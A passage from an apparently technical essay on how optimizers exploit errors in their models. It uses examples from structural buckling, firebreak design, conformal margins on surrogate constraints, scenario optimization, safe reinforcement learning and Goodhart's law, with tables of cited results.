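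Now give every tube the same slight initial bow, enough to raise the compression on the inner side of the tube with R = 1 by 1% at small loads. The bow grows by 1/(1 − r) as before, and the wall wrinkles when the compression on that side reaches its limit:

| Radius | Bows at | Wrinkles at | Predicted strength | Strength with a slight bow | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 81 | 123 | 81 | 79 | 2% |
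| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 121 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 3% |

In the narrow tube, the bow becomes large only near a load of 81, and the wall has plenty of strength left to absorb the extra compression. In the wide tube, the wall wrinkles well before the load is high enough to make the bow grow quickly. The optimized tube has neither margin of safety, and a model that assumes perfectly straight tubes shows no benefit from having one.

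The optimized tube is still the strongest of the three, so choosing it causes no regret, but the model overestimates its strength. A designer who needs a strength of 100 and relies on the prediction will build a tube that collapses, whereas relying on the prediction for the narrow tube would have been nearly harmless.

*Dangers of Structural Optimization*, a 1974 paper by Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, warns that optimization tends to produce structures for which calculations based on a perfect shape are least reliable. An optimizer removes material from any part with strength to spare, until several kinds of failure occur at the same load. Ways of buckling that are mild on their own can then interact, and the combination can be violent and very sensitive to small imperfections.

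*Mode Interaction in Structures* discusses a column, analysed by the Dutch engineer van der Neut, in which two kinds of buckling can together create a sensitivity to imperfections that neither has alone. When the whole column bows, its load stays constant. When its flange plates buckle locally, they can still take more load. But buckled plates make the column less stiff, so it bows at a lower load, and the bowing puts more compression on one of the flanges. When the two buckling loads are close enough together, a slight imperfection reduces the column's strength.

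*Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels* (Butler, Lillico and colleagues, 2001) reports this kind of failure in laboratory tests. The researchers compressed five ribbed aluminium panels, designed by a program that used linear buckling theory, until they collapsed. All five failed through a significant interaction between different kinds of buckling. Butler and colleagues describe a "violently unstable and unpredictable" failure in which the whole panel and its ribs buckle together. This could happen even when the first buckling of the skin had pushed the panel in the opposite direction, so early deformation did not reliably predict the final direction. The tests included only five panels and no ordinary ones for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the violence was due to optimization.

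### Trusses that fail below their predicted load

Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, make a more direct comparison, though in simulation. They designed a column three times as tall as it was wide from 1,504 possible bars, using a quarter of the full volume of material. As with the earlier truss, they minimized compliance. In some runs they required the predicted buckling load to be at least as high as the unoptimized column's, or twice as high. They then loaded each finished design in a more accurate simulation, adding a sideways push of 0.1% of the main load that the optimizer had not allowed for.

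They ran everything twice, once for trusses, whose bars only stretch and shorten, and once for frames, whose bars also resist bending:

| Constraint during design | Truss: compliance | Truss: actual ÷ predicted failure load | Frame: compliance | Frame: actual ÷ predicted failure load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None on buckling | 31.5 | 1.08 | 30.3 | 1.05 |
| Buckling load at least the original | 32.1 | 0.90 | 30.8 | 0.99 |
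| Buckling load at least twice the original | 33.4 | 0.88 | 31.7 | 0.98 |
| Constraints on behaviour after buckling | 37.9 | 1.08 | 41.7 | 1.15 |

The designs in the first row met their predicted buckling loads, but only because those loads were very low. The truss's was 16% of the unoptimized column's, and the frame's was 5%. Adding a buckling constraint raised the predicted loads but left no margin above the requirement. Only the designs for which this constraint was binding failed below their predicted loads. In the truss with the doubled requirement, slightly misaligned bars at the foot gave way and the column suddenly lost strength. The frames did better because their bars kept some resistance to bending.

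Doubling the required buckling load worsened the truss's ratio of actual to predicted load, so raising the requirement further would not have solved the problem. Ferrari and Sigmund instead constrained how the structure behaves just after buckling. If ξ is the size of the buckled deformation, a perfect structure carries roughly its buckling load times 1 + αξ + βξ². If α is not zero, the load falls when the structure buckles to one side. If α is zero and β is negative, the load falls whichever way it buckles. They therefore required α to be almost zero and β to be positive.

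The resulting designs spread their material over many more bars. The truss had 674, compared with 328 for the truss with the basic buckling constraint. The designs carried more than their predicted load, which was already much higher than required, so the buckling constraint no longer limited them. But compliance was 20.5% higher for the truss and 37.4% higher for the frame than in the designs with no buckling constraint. Protecting the robust truss in the last section against small stray loads raised compliance by only 0.2%.

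Ferrari and Sigmund's second example supports Thompson and Hunt's argument less well, because it shows that some structures are sensitive to imperfections whether or not they are optimized. An L-shaped frame failed about 13% below its predicted load before optimization, and about 10% below its predicted load after optimization with a buckling constraint.

### Putting the imperfection into the model

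Bushnell used an optimizer to find the lightest ribbed cylinder that could carry 3,000 pounds per inch of its edge, with and without an initial imperfection in the model. For a perfect cylinder, the optimizer reduced the margin against buckling of the whole shell almost to zero, along with the margins against several kinds of local buckling. For a cylinder with a slight initial waviness, it left the whole-shell margin well above zero. The waviness grows as the column's bow does, so a wavy cylinder close to whole-shell buckling would bend enough to overload its skin and ribs. The optimizer kept the margin because the model included this effect.

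The perfect cylinder weighed 31.8 pounds, but Bushnell dismisses it as impractical because nobody can make one. Four designs with realistic waviness weighed between 39.4 and 41.9 pounds. A common alternative is to treat the shell as perfect and multiply the load by a safety factor. Doubling the load gave a weight of 46.8 pounds, and in a more detailed simulation the shell still collapsed at its edge in a way the design program could not predict. The safety factor made the shell heavier than necessary and put the extra metal where a perfect cylinder would need it.

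An assumed imperfection can also be too large. One setting of the program gave a 56.3-pound cylinder, which Bushnell considers too conservative because an inspector would probably notice waviness that severe.

Designers can also try to reduce the spread in strength. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, optimized a star-shaped dome with random errors in its shape. When they rewarded a small spread in the buckling load as well as a high average, the spread fell to 49% and the average to 65% of their values in the design with the highest average. Whether this dome is safer depends on how large the spread was to begin with. If the buckling loads are normally distributed, the load that the dome exceeds 95% of the time improves only if the original spread was more than 42% of the original average.

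### Forests with firebreaks

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle think the same trade-off is common in systems that design or evolution has shaped for high performance. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates it with a forest on a grid, where a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The objective, called the yield, is the average density of trees left standing. If trees grow at random, the yield collapses once they are dense enough for one connected cluster to span the forest. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can plant far more densely and leave empty strips as firebreaks. On a 32-by-32 grid, this gave yields above 0.9.

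Suppose a smaller forest has 100 acres in a row and room for one firebreak, and 90% of sparks land in the first 10 acres. The best place for the firebreak is right after the tenth acre, where the average fire burns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 acres. With the firebreak in the middle, every fire would burn 50 acres. If the sparks instead fall evenly over the whole forest, the average loss with the optimized firebreak rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82 acres, while the loss with the firebreak in the middle stays at 50.

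Carlson and Doyle find both kinds of fragility in their larger model. The optimized forest tolerates the sparks its designer planned for, but one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and a change in where the sparks land makes large fires common. Small changes do not alter the pattern of fires in a random forest. Carlson and Doyle suggest the usual engineering remedy, which is to stop short of the highest yield, and they stress that the model is not meant to be realistic.

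As with the optimized tube, the optimizer puts no resources into hazards that the model leaves out. But the forest has no equivalent of the interaction between kinds of buckling; a badly placed firebreak only protects the wrong trees.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer argue in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) that the optimized forest is dangerous even if the designer has made no mistakes. Maximizing the average yield leaves very large blocks of trees where sparks are rare, so disastrous fires still happen occasionally. They replaced the yield with an objective that penalizes large losses more than proportionally. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, this made the loss of the whole forest impossible and lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty. They conjecture that smaller blocks would also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks and from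 changed spark patterns, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Limits that models get right

Some limits, such as the rule that a farmer cannot plant a negative amount of wheat, contain no estimate and so cannot be wrong. People have tested other limits more thoroughly than anything inside them. A manufacturer that loads sample cables until they break may know the breaking load better than it knows how far the cable stretches under everyday use. Long experience near a limit can also make a model accurate there, because the standard error of a fitted line depends on the distance from the data, not from the limit. If the plant's 100 records are evenly spread between 90 and 99 tonnes, the standard error is 0.23 times the noise at 100 tonnes and 1.33 times the noise at 60. A plant that already runs close to its limit may therefore have a good model of the safe side, though it has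 no records above 99 tonnes.

Models can also be wrong in the safe direction. Ferrari and Sigmund found that a linear calculation put the buckling load of an unoptimized deep beam, clamped at both ends, at about a quarter of its true value, because it left out how the beam stiffens as it bends. Relying on that figure would waste material without making the beam fail. But such errors should be rarer among the designs an optimizer returns, because it tends not to select designs whose performance its model underestimates.

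## Testing a constraint at the decision the optimizer returns

The optimizer's plan broke the plant's true limit half the time, though random plans hardly ever did. The same gap can appear when the whole constraint is a fitted model. A water company can simulate the pressure that a set of pipes would give at every junction, but the simulation is often too slow to run for every design an optimizer considers. The company therefore fits a fast formula, called a surrogate, to some simulated designs and uses it in place of the simulation to check the pressure constraint during optimization.

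The formula may be right about 99% of random designs and still be wrong about most of the cheap designs it accepts, because thin pipes lower the cost but also cause the pressure to fall short.

### A margin from held-out plans

Conformal prediction sets a margin without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. Write the true constraint as h(x) ≤ 0 and the surrogate as ĥ(x). The residual, h(x) − ĥ(x), is positive where the surrogate makes an optimistic error. To get a margin that covers 90% of random plans:

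1. Draw 99 random plans that played no part in fitting the surrogate, and run the simulator on each.
2. Sort the 99 residuals and call the 90th smallest q̂.
3. Accept a plan only if ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0.

If we draw one more random plan, its residual is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so it is at most q̂ 90% of the time. The margin then covers the plan, meaning that h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + q̂. Any covered plan that passes step 3 is truly feasible. In general, with m held-out plans and a target coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the residual of rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

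The argument requires the extra plan to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, so that every rank is equally likely. A returned decision isn't exchangeable with them, because the optimizer chose it using both ĥ and q̂. In 2025 Daniel Ovalle and colleagues introduced C-MICL, a method that builds conformal margins into an optimizer, and proved that its decisions are feasible with the stated probability. Their proof assumes that, among plans with the same true feasibility, acceptance by the optimizer is independent of coverage by the margin. This is a strong assumption, because whenever the optimizer accepts an infeasible plan, the margin has failed to cover that plan.

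### A counterexample on a square

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that coverage of random plans puts no limit on how often returned decisions fail. In its example, a plan is a point (u, v), with both numbers between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the surrogate ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so the residual is u. For random plans, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a margin with 90% coverage is about 0.9, and the optimizer may use any plan with v ≤ 0.1.

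Only 5% of the plans in that strip break the true constraint, but the returned decisions can break it far more often. Every objective in the example rewards a larger v, so the solver always picks v = 0.1. Some objectives also reward a larger u, and for those the solver returns (1, 0.1), which is infeasible. The others reward a smaller u, and for those it returns (0, 0.1), which is feasible. If 70% of the objectives reward a larger u, 70% of the returned decisions break the true constraint.

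Raising the coverage to 99% moves the bad decision to (1, 0.01), which is still infeasible. The violation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, which would help if the limit were soft, but failures are as frequent as before.

The surrogate in this example errs only on the unsafe side, which may seem unfair. Thind and colleagues therefore repeat the example with the least-squares fit, which requires v ≤ 0.5 and has residuals that average zero. The margin falls to 0.4, so the optimizer may again use any plan with v ≤ 0.1, and the same decisions fail.

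### Why reweighting the held-out plans fails

An analyst might give more weight to held-out plans from regions the optimizer favours. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues proposed this in 2022 for the design of biological molecules, where a model's predictions likewise determine which candidates people test. If the selection process picks from a region three times as often as random sampling does, each residual from that region counts three times.

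On the square, every returned decision lies on the line v = 0.1. A random plan has zero chance of landing exactly on that line, so the required weight would be a positive number divided by zero, and no held-out plan lies there to be weighted.

Thind and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the learned constraint binds at the returned decision, the residuals have a continuous distribution, and any extra correction was fixed without looking at the held-out plans. Different values of q̂ give boundaries that do not overlap, so fewer than 10 boundaries can each hold more than a tenth of the probability, fewer than 100 can each hold more than a hundredth, and so on. Therefore, only countably many boundaries can have positive probability. Because q̂ varies continuously, the chance that it gives one of these boundaries is zero.

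Reweighting also fails if the constraint binds for only some objectives. In one study, the returned decision lay within a millionth of the boundary 64% of the time for a reactor and 70% for a chemical plant.

### The reactor, the chemical plant and the water network

Thind and colleagues tested conformal margins on three simulated problems. A methane reactor has to produce enough benzene, the Williams–Otto chemical plant has to produce enough of its product, and a model of Hanoi's water network has to keep a pressure head of 30 metres at every junction. They solved each problem for 1,000 objectives, 200 for each of five fitted surrogates, and checked every returned decision in the simulator:

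| Problem | Decisions that fail with no margin | Decisions that fail with a conformal margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The same margins covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random plans. In six of the 15 runs, the margin slightly increased the number of failures. In two of those six, it was negative and so loosened the limit. In the other four, it was positive but moved some decisions to places where the surrogate was worse.

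The table slightly understates how much a margin can help. Thind and colleagues had fitted these surrogates to overestimate the constraint at most training points, which already built in a sort of margin and left little for the conformal step to add. That built-in margin also makes the failure rates more striking, because a surrogate that errs on the safe side for most plans still failed on a third to a half of the returned ones.

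A separate experiment measured coverage directly on the reactor and the chemical plant. Its 30 runs used two types of surrogate (a formula and a small neural network) and two types of margin (a constant, and one that grows where a second network expects larger errors). The margins covered 89.5% to 99.0% of random plans, but for the decisions the optimizer returned, coverage was below 90% in 26 runs and as low as 17%. The other four runs all used the formula and the growing margin on the reactor.

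### Near the limit, or chosen by the optimizer?

Surrogates are often inaccurate near a limit because data there are sparse, which could explain the lost coverage even without the optimizer's selection. To test this, Thind and colleagues collected "matched-boundary" points, which are random plans that the optimizer did not choose but that lie about as close to the surrogate's boundary as the returned decisions do. If inaccuracy near the limit were the only cause, both groups would lose coverage.

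In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower at the returned decisions than at the matched points. For the reactor with the formula and the growing margin, the boundary band was so narrow that three of the five runs found no matched points. The result is also evidence against a rough version of reweighting that gives extra weight to held-out plans in a thin band around the boundary, since most of those plans are well covered.

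The matching controls for distance to the boundary but not for position along it. A linear objective pushes the solver toward the corners of the allowed ranges, where data are scarce. The solver also tends to select points where an optimistic error makes a plan with a good objective value look feasible. Both effects result from how the solver chooses a point, and the experiment can't separate them. On the square, only the first effect occurs, and it is enough to cause the failure.

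Thind and colleagues then weakened each objective's pull toward the true limit by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed point well inside it. They raised the penalty's weight in steps from 0 to 1,000 and kept the surrogate and the margin the same. Coverage at the returned decisions rose with the penalty and reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. By itself, this shows only that decisions far from the limit are easy to cover. Together with the matched points, it is good evidence that the objective's pull causes the loss of coverage.

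Demanding more coverage of random plans helps slowly and then costs a lot. On the reactor, with a constant margin, the results over five repetitions were:

| Intended coverage of random plans | Coverage of returned decisions, formula | Coverage of returned decisions, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50–68% | 15–51% |
| 90% | 53–71% | 19–60% |
| 95% | 58–78% | 46–74% |
| 98% | 63–80% | 46–84% |
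| 99% | 100% | 76–96% |

At 99% the formula finally protected its returned decisions, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than at 90%. The neural network still did not protect its own returned decisions at 99%.

### Calibrating on returned decisions

Thind and colleagues propose setting the margin using the decisions that the optimizer returns, a method they call selected-risk calibration. The selected risk is the probability that the returned decision violates the true constraint when the objective is drawn at random.

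The analyst starts with several shapes of margin, from a constant to one proportional to the surrogate's estimated error, and scales each until it worsens the objective by the same amount. The analyst then solves 300 objectives with each shape, keeps the shape with the fewest violations, and fixes that margin. Its violation count is biased low because the analyst chose the margin for having the lowest count. The analyst therefore finishes by solving 300 new objectives with the fixed margin and checking each decision in the simulator.

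In their study, a margin passed if at most 19 of those 300 decisions failed. The target was a selected risk of 12%, which would produce 36 failures on average. A margin with a risk above 12% has less than a 1 in 800 chance of producing 19 or fewer failures. The study tested 40 margins, so the chance of wrongly certifying at least one was at most 40/800, or 5%. With only one margin to test, up to 26 failures would have been acceptable at the same 5% level.

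Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. Thind and colleagues tried 22 of those on 200 new objectives each, and the highest violation rate was 5%. They also tried eight of the 12 rejected margins, which had violation rates between 13% and 20%. Repeating the certification with new objectives changed one of the 40 verdicts, for a margin that had 18 failures the first time and 28 the second.

A constant margin was selected 22 times out of 24 on the reactor, partly because ties went to the simpler shape, but never on the chemical plant. On the reactor, a constant margin was often good enough once its size was set using decisions the optimizer returned rather than random plans.

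For one reactor surrogate and one plant surrogate, no margin passed at any of the costs tried. The method correctly returns nothing in these cases, but this leaves the user without a plan.

### The remedies at equal cost

Any margin can reduce violations if it is large enough, so a fair comparison has to hold the sacrifice constant. Thind and colleagues adjusted each remedy until it gave up the same objective value, and then counted violations. Each cell below gives the violation rate at a small budget and at one four times as large, which is what C-MICL costs at its published setting:

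| Remedy | Reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant padding | 44% → 26% | 34% → 20% | 41% → 22% |
| Stricter coverage of random plans | 41% → 29% | 29% → 20% | 37% → 8% |
| Trust region (a box around the data) | 39% → 28% | 26% → 26% | 38% → 20% |
| C-MICL, a margin scaled to estimated error | 48% → 33% | 36% → 34% | 42% → 44% |
| C-MICL, retrained with returned decisions | 49% → 12% | 36% → 23% | 43% → 43% |
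| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 42% → 7% | 18% → 8% | 35% → 10% |

Some of these averages leave out surrogates whose costs could not be matched. The correction in the last row is more elaborate than the margins in the certification study. It adds a smooth function, fitted to lie above about 90% of the errors that remain at returned decisions, points near the boundary and some random plans. Across all budgets and baselines, it had no more violations than the baseline in 57 of 62 comparisons.

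Retraining C-MICL's error estimate on the same extra points improved it a lot on the reactor but not at all on the water network, so the extra data do not explain the whole advantage. The simpler remedies did best on the water network. Its surrogate explained over 99% of the variation in its training data, compared with 76% to 90% for the other two surrogates, so there was probably less error for an elaborate correction to fix.

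None of the rates in the table is certified. At the small budget, the fitted correction still failed 42% of the time on the reactor, so a certification test with a 12% target would almost certainly reject it.

A trust region keeps the optimizer near the training data. The box limits each variable separately, so it still contains corners with no data. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, is tighter. On the reactor and the chemical plant, even its cheapest setting cost 1.03 to 4.77 times as much as the larger budget, and 4.5% to 31.5% of its decisions still failed. Staying among the data limits extrapolation, but a surrogate also makes errors between data points, and the optimizer can find those too.

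### What a certificate costs and covers

Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs: 1,500 to compare five shapes and 300 for the final test. Thind and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could use those runs to fit a better surrogate instead. They did not test that alternative, so it is unclear which approach makes better use of a limited number of runs.

The certificate also depends on the mix of objectives. The mix tested had equal shares of five families, so a 12% risk overall could mean a 60% risk in one family and none in the other four. If a tenth of future objectives came from some other source, the guaranteed limit would rise from 12% to 22%. Two of the five families are designed to steer the solver toward plans where the surrogate is known to be too optimistic, which makes the mix harsher than many real ones. The experiment in which coverage fell to 17% drew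 its objectives without regard to the surrogate's errors.

A certificate is also specific to the solver used in the test. Another solver, or the same one with a different number of starting points, may return different decisions and so needs a new test.

### Scenario optimization

An analyst can sometimes have a guarantee for the chosen plan without a separate test. Suppose a plant's true limit varies from day to day, and the operator has recorded it exactly on 99 days and runs the plant at the lowest recorded limit. The plant will exceed tomorrow's limit only if that limit is the lowest of the hundred, which has a probability of 1 in 100. This guarantee holds even though the operator used the same data to choose the plan.

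Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied the general method, now known as scenario optimization. The constraint depends on something random, such as weather or demand, and each sampled value is a scenario. The analyst samples N scenarios and finds the best plan that is feasible in all of them. The plan's violation probability is the chance that it is infeasible in a new scenario. For a convex problem with d variables, the expected violation probability is at most d/(N + 1).

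The proof considers N + 1 scenarios and leaves out one at a time. It assumes that every version of the problem has exactly one best plan.

- Leave out one scenario and find the best plan for the other N. If this plan is also feasible in the omitted scenario, it is the best plan for all N + 1, so the omission changed nothing.
- The new plan can therefore violate the omitted scenario only if the omission changes the best plan. A scenario with this property is a support constraint.
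- A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) states. The farm's best plan, for example, sits where two lines cross, and removing any other line leaves it there.
- At most d of the N + 1 omissions can therefore produce a violation. The scenarios are independent draws from the same source, so each is equally likely to be one of these, and the chance that the last one is violated by the plan built from the other N is at most d/(N + 1).

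The binding constraints include every support constraint, but *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out that they can include others too. When several constraints meet at the same plan, some may be redundant, and the true violation probability can then be well below the bound.

With two variables and 99 scenarios, the bound is 2%. For a problem with 1,000 variables, like PILOT4, a bound of 5% takes 19,999 scenarios. These bounds apply to the average over samples, and an unlucky sample can exceed them. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the exact distribution of the violation probability for problems that always have d support constraints. With two variables and 99 scenarios, it exceeds 4.7% for about one sample in twenty.

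The reasoning is close to the ranking argument behind conformal margins, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) connects the two theories. A conformal margin's guarantee is about another random plan, while the scenario guarantee is about how the plan the optimizer chose fares against another random constraint. Scenario theory bounds the chosen plan's risk without additional samples, a point *Scen-Opt* (2026) stresses in presenting a software toolbox for the method.

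Scenarios don't solve the reactor problem because the method requires a correct rule for deciding whether a plan is feasible in each scenario. If the gauge that recorded the plant's 99 limits always read far too high, the plant would break its limit almost every day, and the bound would still be 1%. A surrogate's error is of this kind. It is one fixed, unknown function, so an analyst cannot sample a hundred versions of it the way an operator samples a hundred days. Many surrogates are also not convex, and for those d no longer caps the number of support constraints.

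### Refitting near the solution

The model needs to be accurate only around the plan the optimizer returns, so an analyst can fit a new model there. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) presents a method of doing this for problems where nobody can collect new data during the search. At each step, the method fits a simple model to the data nearest the current plan, optimizes within the convex hull of those data, and uses the result as the next plan.

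In one illustration, the true constraint is quadratic, the data are noisy, and a plan is feasible if the constraint's value is at most 0. A straight-line model fitted to 66 nearby points led to a plan with a true value of 0.141. Refitting the model with 30 points around that plan led to a new plan with a true value of 0.032. Refitting once more lowered the value to 0.020, which is still infeasible.

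The violation shrank by 86%, but all three plans were infeasible. This is a single example with three steps, and with other data the plans might have been feasible. Even so, refitting has a similar effect to giving the plant a better model. The overshoot gets smaller, but a sharp limit still requires a margin.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, use the optimizer's decisions to train models that predict quantities in the constraints, such as customer demand on a delivery route. If the prediction is too low, the van may not have room for the load, and if it is too high, the route is needlessly expensive. During training, they solve the routing problem with the predicted demand and penalize the model if the solution is infeasible under the true demand. They also penalize predictions that rule out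 the route that is best under the true demand, and the user sets the balance between the two penalties. The method gives no guarantee for a new decision, though an analyst could certify its output afterwards, as Thind and colleagues do.

### Learned costs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous events, such as collisions, and a limit on the total cost. The program must estimate future costs from experience, and it uses those estimates to choose its actions.

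Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain why the cost estimates are too low. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, training moves it toward the actions with the lowest estimated cost. This is the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed, since the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Each step's estimate is also used to compute the estimate for the step before it, so the errors accumulate.

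During training, two standard methods consistently estimated costs far below the average true cost over 1,000 trial runs. A proposed remedy, which stores the unsafe situations the program has encountered and adds an extra cost near them, greatly reduced violations. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant lowered the reward and was not reliably safer. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

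Assuming a normal distribution can also lead to underestimating how often a limit will be exceeded. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run while exceeding an energy budget no more than 2% of the time. The budget was typically about 6.1 standard deviations above the robot's average energy use. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding it would be around one in a billion, but the robot exceeded it about 0.2% of the time, roughly two million times as often.

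Their own method instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. The chance of being at least z standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + z²), or 2.6% for z = 6.1. The true rate of exceeding the budget was far lower, at 0.2%, so the method was safe but gave up a lot of reward. Its reward was 81, compared with 203 for a rival method that exceeded the budget 3% of the time.

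*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes a cautious approach. It trains four cost estimators and uses the highest estimate, so that one low estimate cannot make an action look safe. The agent behaved more conservatively in the task with the largest prediction errors.

Planning with learned predictions can lead to more constraint violations or less progress on the task, depending on how the planner ranks the two. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) had planners push a block past an obstacle to a goal, first with exact knowledge of the simulation and then with learned predictions. Their own planner, which prioritizes progress over avoiding the obstacle, violated the obstacle constraint 0.5% of the time with exact knowledge and 10.4% with learned predictions. A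 planner that puts all the constraints before the task stayed at 0.4%, but the block's average final distance from the goal rose from 21 pixels to 105. The planners also searched fewer candidate plans when using learned predictions, which may account for some of this lost progress.

A policy can also keep its cost low by never completing the task. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that competing methods often did this by staying in safe regions.

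Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, saw both kinds of failure. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the program underestimated them early in training and exceeded its limit. In a simulated overtaking task, one existing method ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test drives and crashed in 97. Li and colleagues' own method never ran out of time and crashed in 99, so the existing method's extra caution made it almost no safer. They trained each method only once on this task, so another training run might give different numbers.

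## When a proxy stops tracking its target at extreme values

A surrogate for a constraint can be accurate for random plans and wrong for the ones an optimizer returns. The same can happen with an objective. People often can't measure the quantity they want (the target), so they optimize a proxy, a measured quantity that tends to rise and fall with it. For example, a university that wants good scientists might count citations. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

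### Seven-footers and the tallest man on record

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes four ways a proxy can stop tracking its target. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the target plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be only 6′3″. Garrabrant lists the optimizer's curse as another example, with the estimated value as the proxy and the true value as the target.

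Extremal Goodhart occurs when cases with extreme proxy values are very different from the ordinary cases in which people saw the proxy track the target. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A basketball coach who knew only people's heights would do well to choose a seven-footer over someone of average height, but the same rule would fail with Wadlow.

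The other two kinds are causal Goodhart, where someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target (practising basketball to grow taller), and adversarial Goodhart, where other people game the proxy (players lying about their height).

Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal Goodhart includes something like a feasible set. The proxy and the target are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a circle are possible. If the circle has a radius of 5 and the correlation is 0.8, the target averages about 2.4 at a proxy of 3. Searching more points turns up higher proxies, but the target can be at most 2.2 at a proxy of 4.5, 1.0 at 4.9, and 0 at 5. Near the maximum proxy, the circle limits the target so tightly that the correlation hardly matters.

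Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose the target equals m − 0.02m³, where m is the proxy. When m is between 0 and 1, the cubic term is at most 0.02, so an analyst with data from that range will probably conclude that the target equals the proxy. In fact the target peaks at 2.7, when m is about 4.1, and falls to −10 when m is 10. The column whose bow grew much faster than a fitted straight line predicted was an example of model insufficiency.

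In a change of regime, the relationship between proxy and target changes beyond some point, so even a perfect fit to the ordinary range does not help predict the target past that point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

### One error in a thousand

A proxy can also fail at extreme values when its error is independent of the target. Suppose the target is standard normal, and the proxy equals the target except that one time in a thousand, at random, it is 10 too high. The error has a variance of about 0.1, so the correlation between proxy and target is still high, at 1/√1.1, or about 0.95.

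Now select every option whose proxy is above a cut-off t. Let Q(t) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and φ(t) the height of the bell curve at t. The average of the variable above t is φ(t)/Q(t). For cut-offs up to about 5, practically every option with an error gets in, and those options have an average target of 0. The average target of everything selected is therefore

0.999φ(t) / (0.999Q(t) + 0.001)

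The last column of the table replaces the rare error with a normal error of the same variance:

| Cut-off | Share of selected options with an error | Average target | Average target if the error is normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.001 | 4.7 |

The average target among the selected options peaks at about 2.4, when the cut-off is also about 2.4 and selects one option in 120. A higher cut-off removes good options much faster than it removes errors. True targets above 5 occur about three times in ten million, while errors occur once in a thousand.

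The average target eventually recovers as the cut-off rises. At a cut-off of 12, only one option in 44,000 has a proxy high enough to be selected. All of these options have an error, but they also have a true target above 2, so their average target is back to 2.4.

An optimizer usually takes the single highest proxy it finds instead of applying a cut-off:

| Random options searched | Average target of the option with the highest proxy | Average target with a perfect proxy |
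| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Searching 1,000 options gives a worse result than searching 100, because the larger search has a 63% chance of including at least one error. Very large searches include many errors and select the best of them, so the result improves again, but a search needs more than 50,000 options to do better than a search of 100.

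### Why normal errors are benign

With normal errors, selecting harder always helps. Let the target have mean 0 and variance τ², and let the error be independent of it, with mean 0 and variance σ². The shrinkage formula then puts the expected target at a proxy of m at wm, where

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is a straight line in m that rises without limit. In the example, w is 0.91, so each extra unit of proxy brings 0.91 units of target, whether the proxy is 1 or 10.

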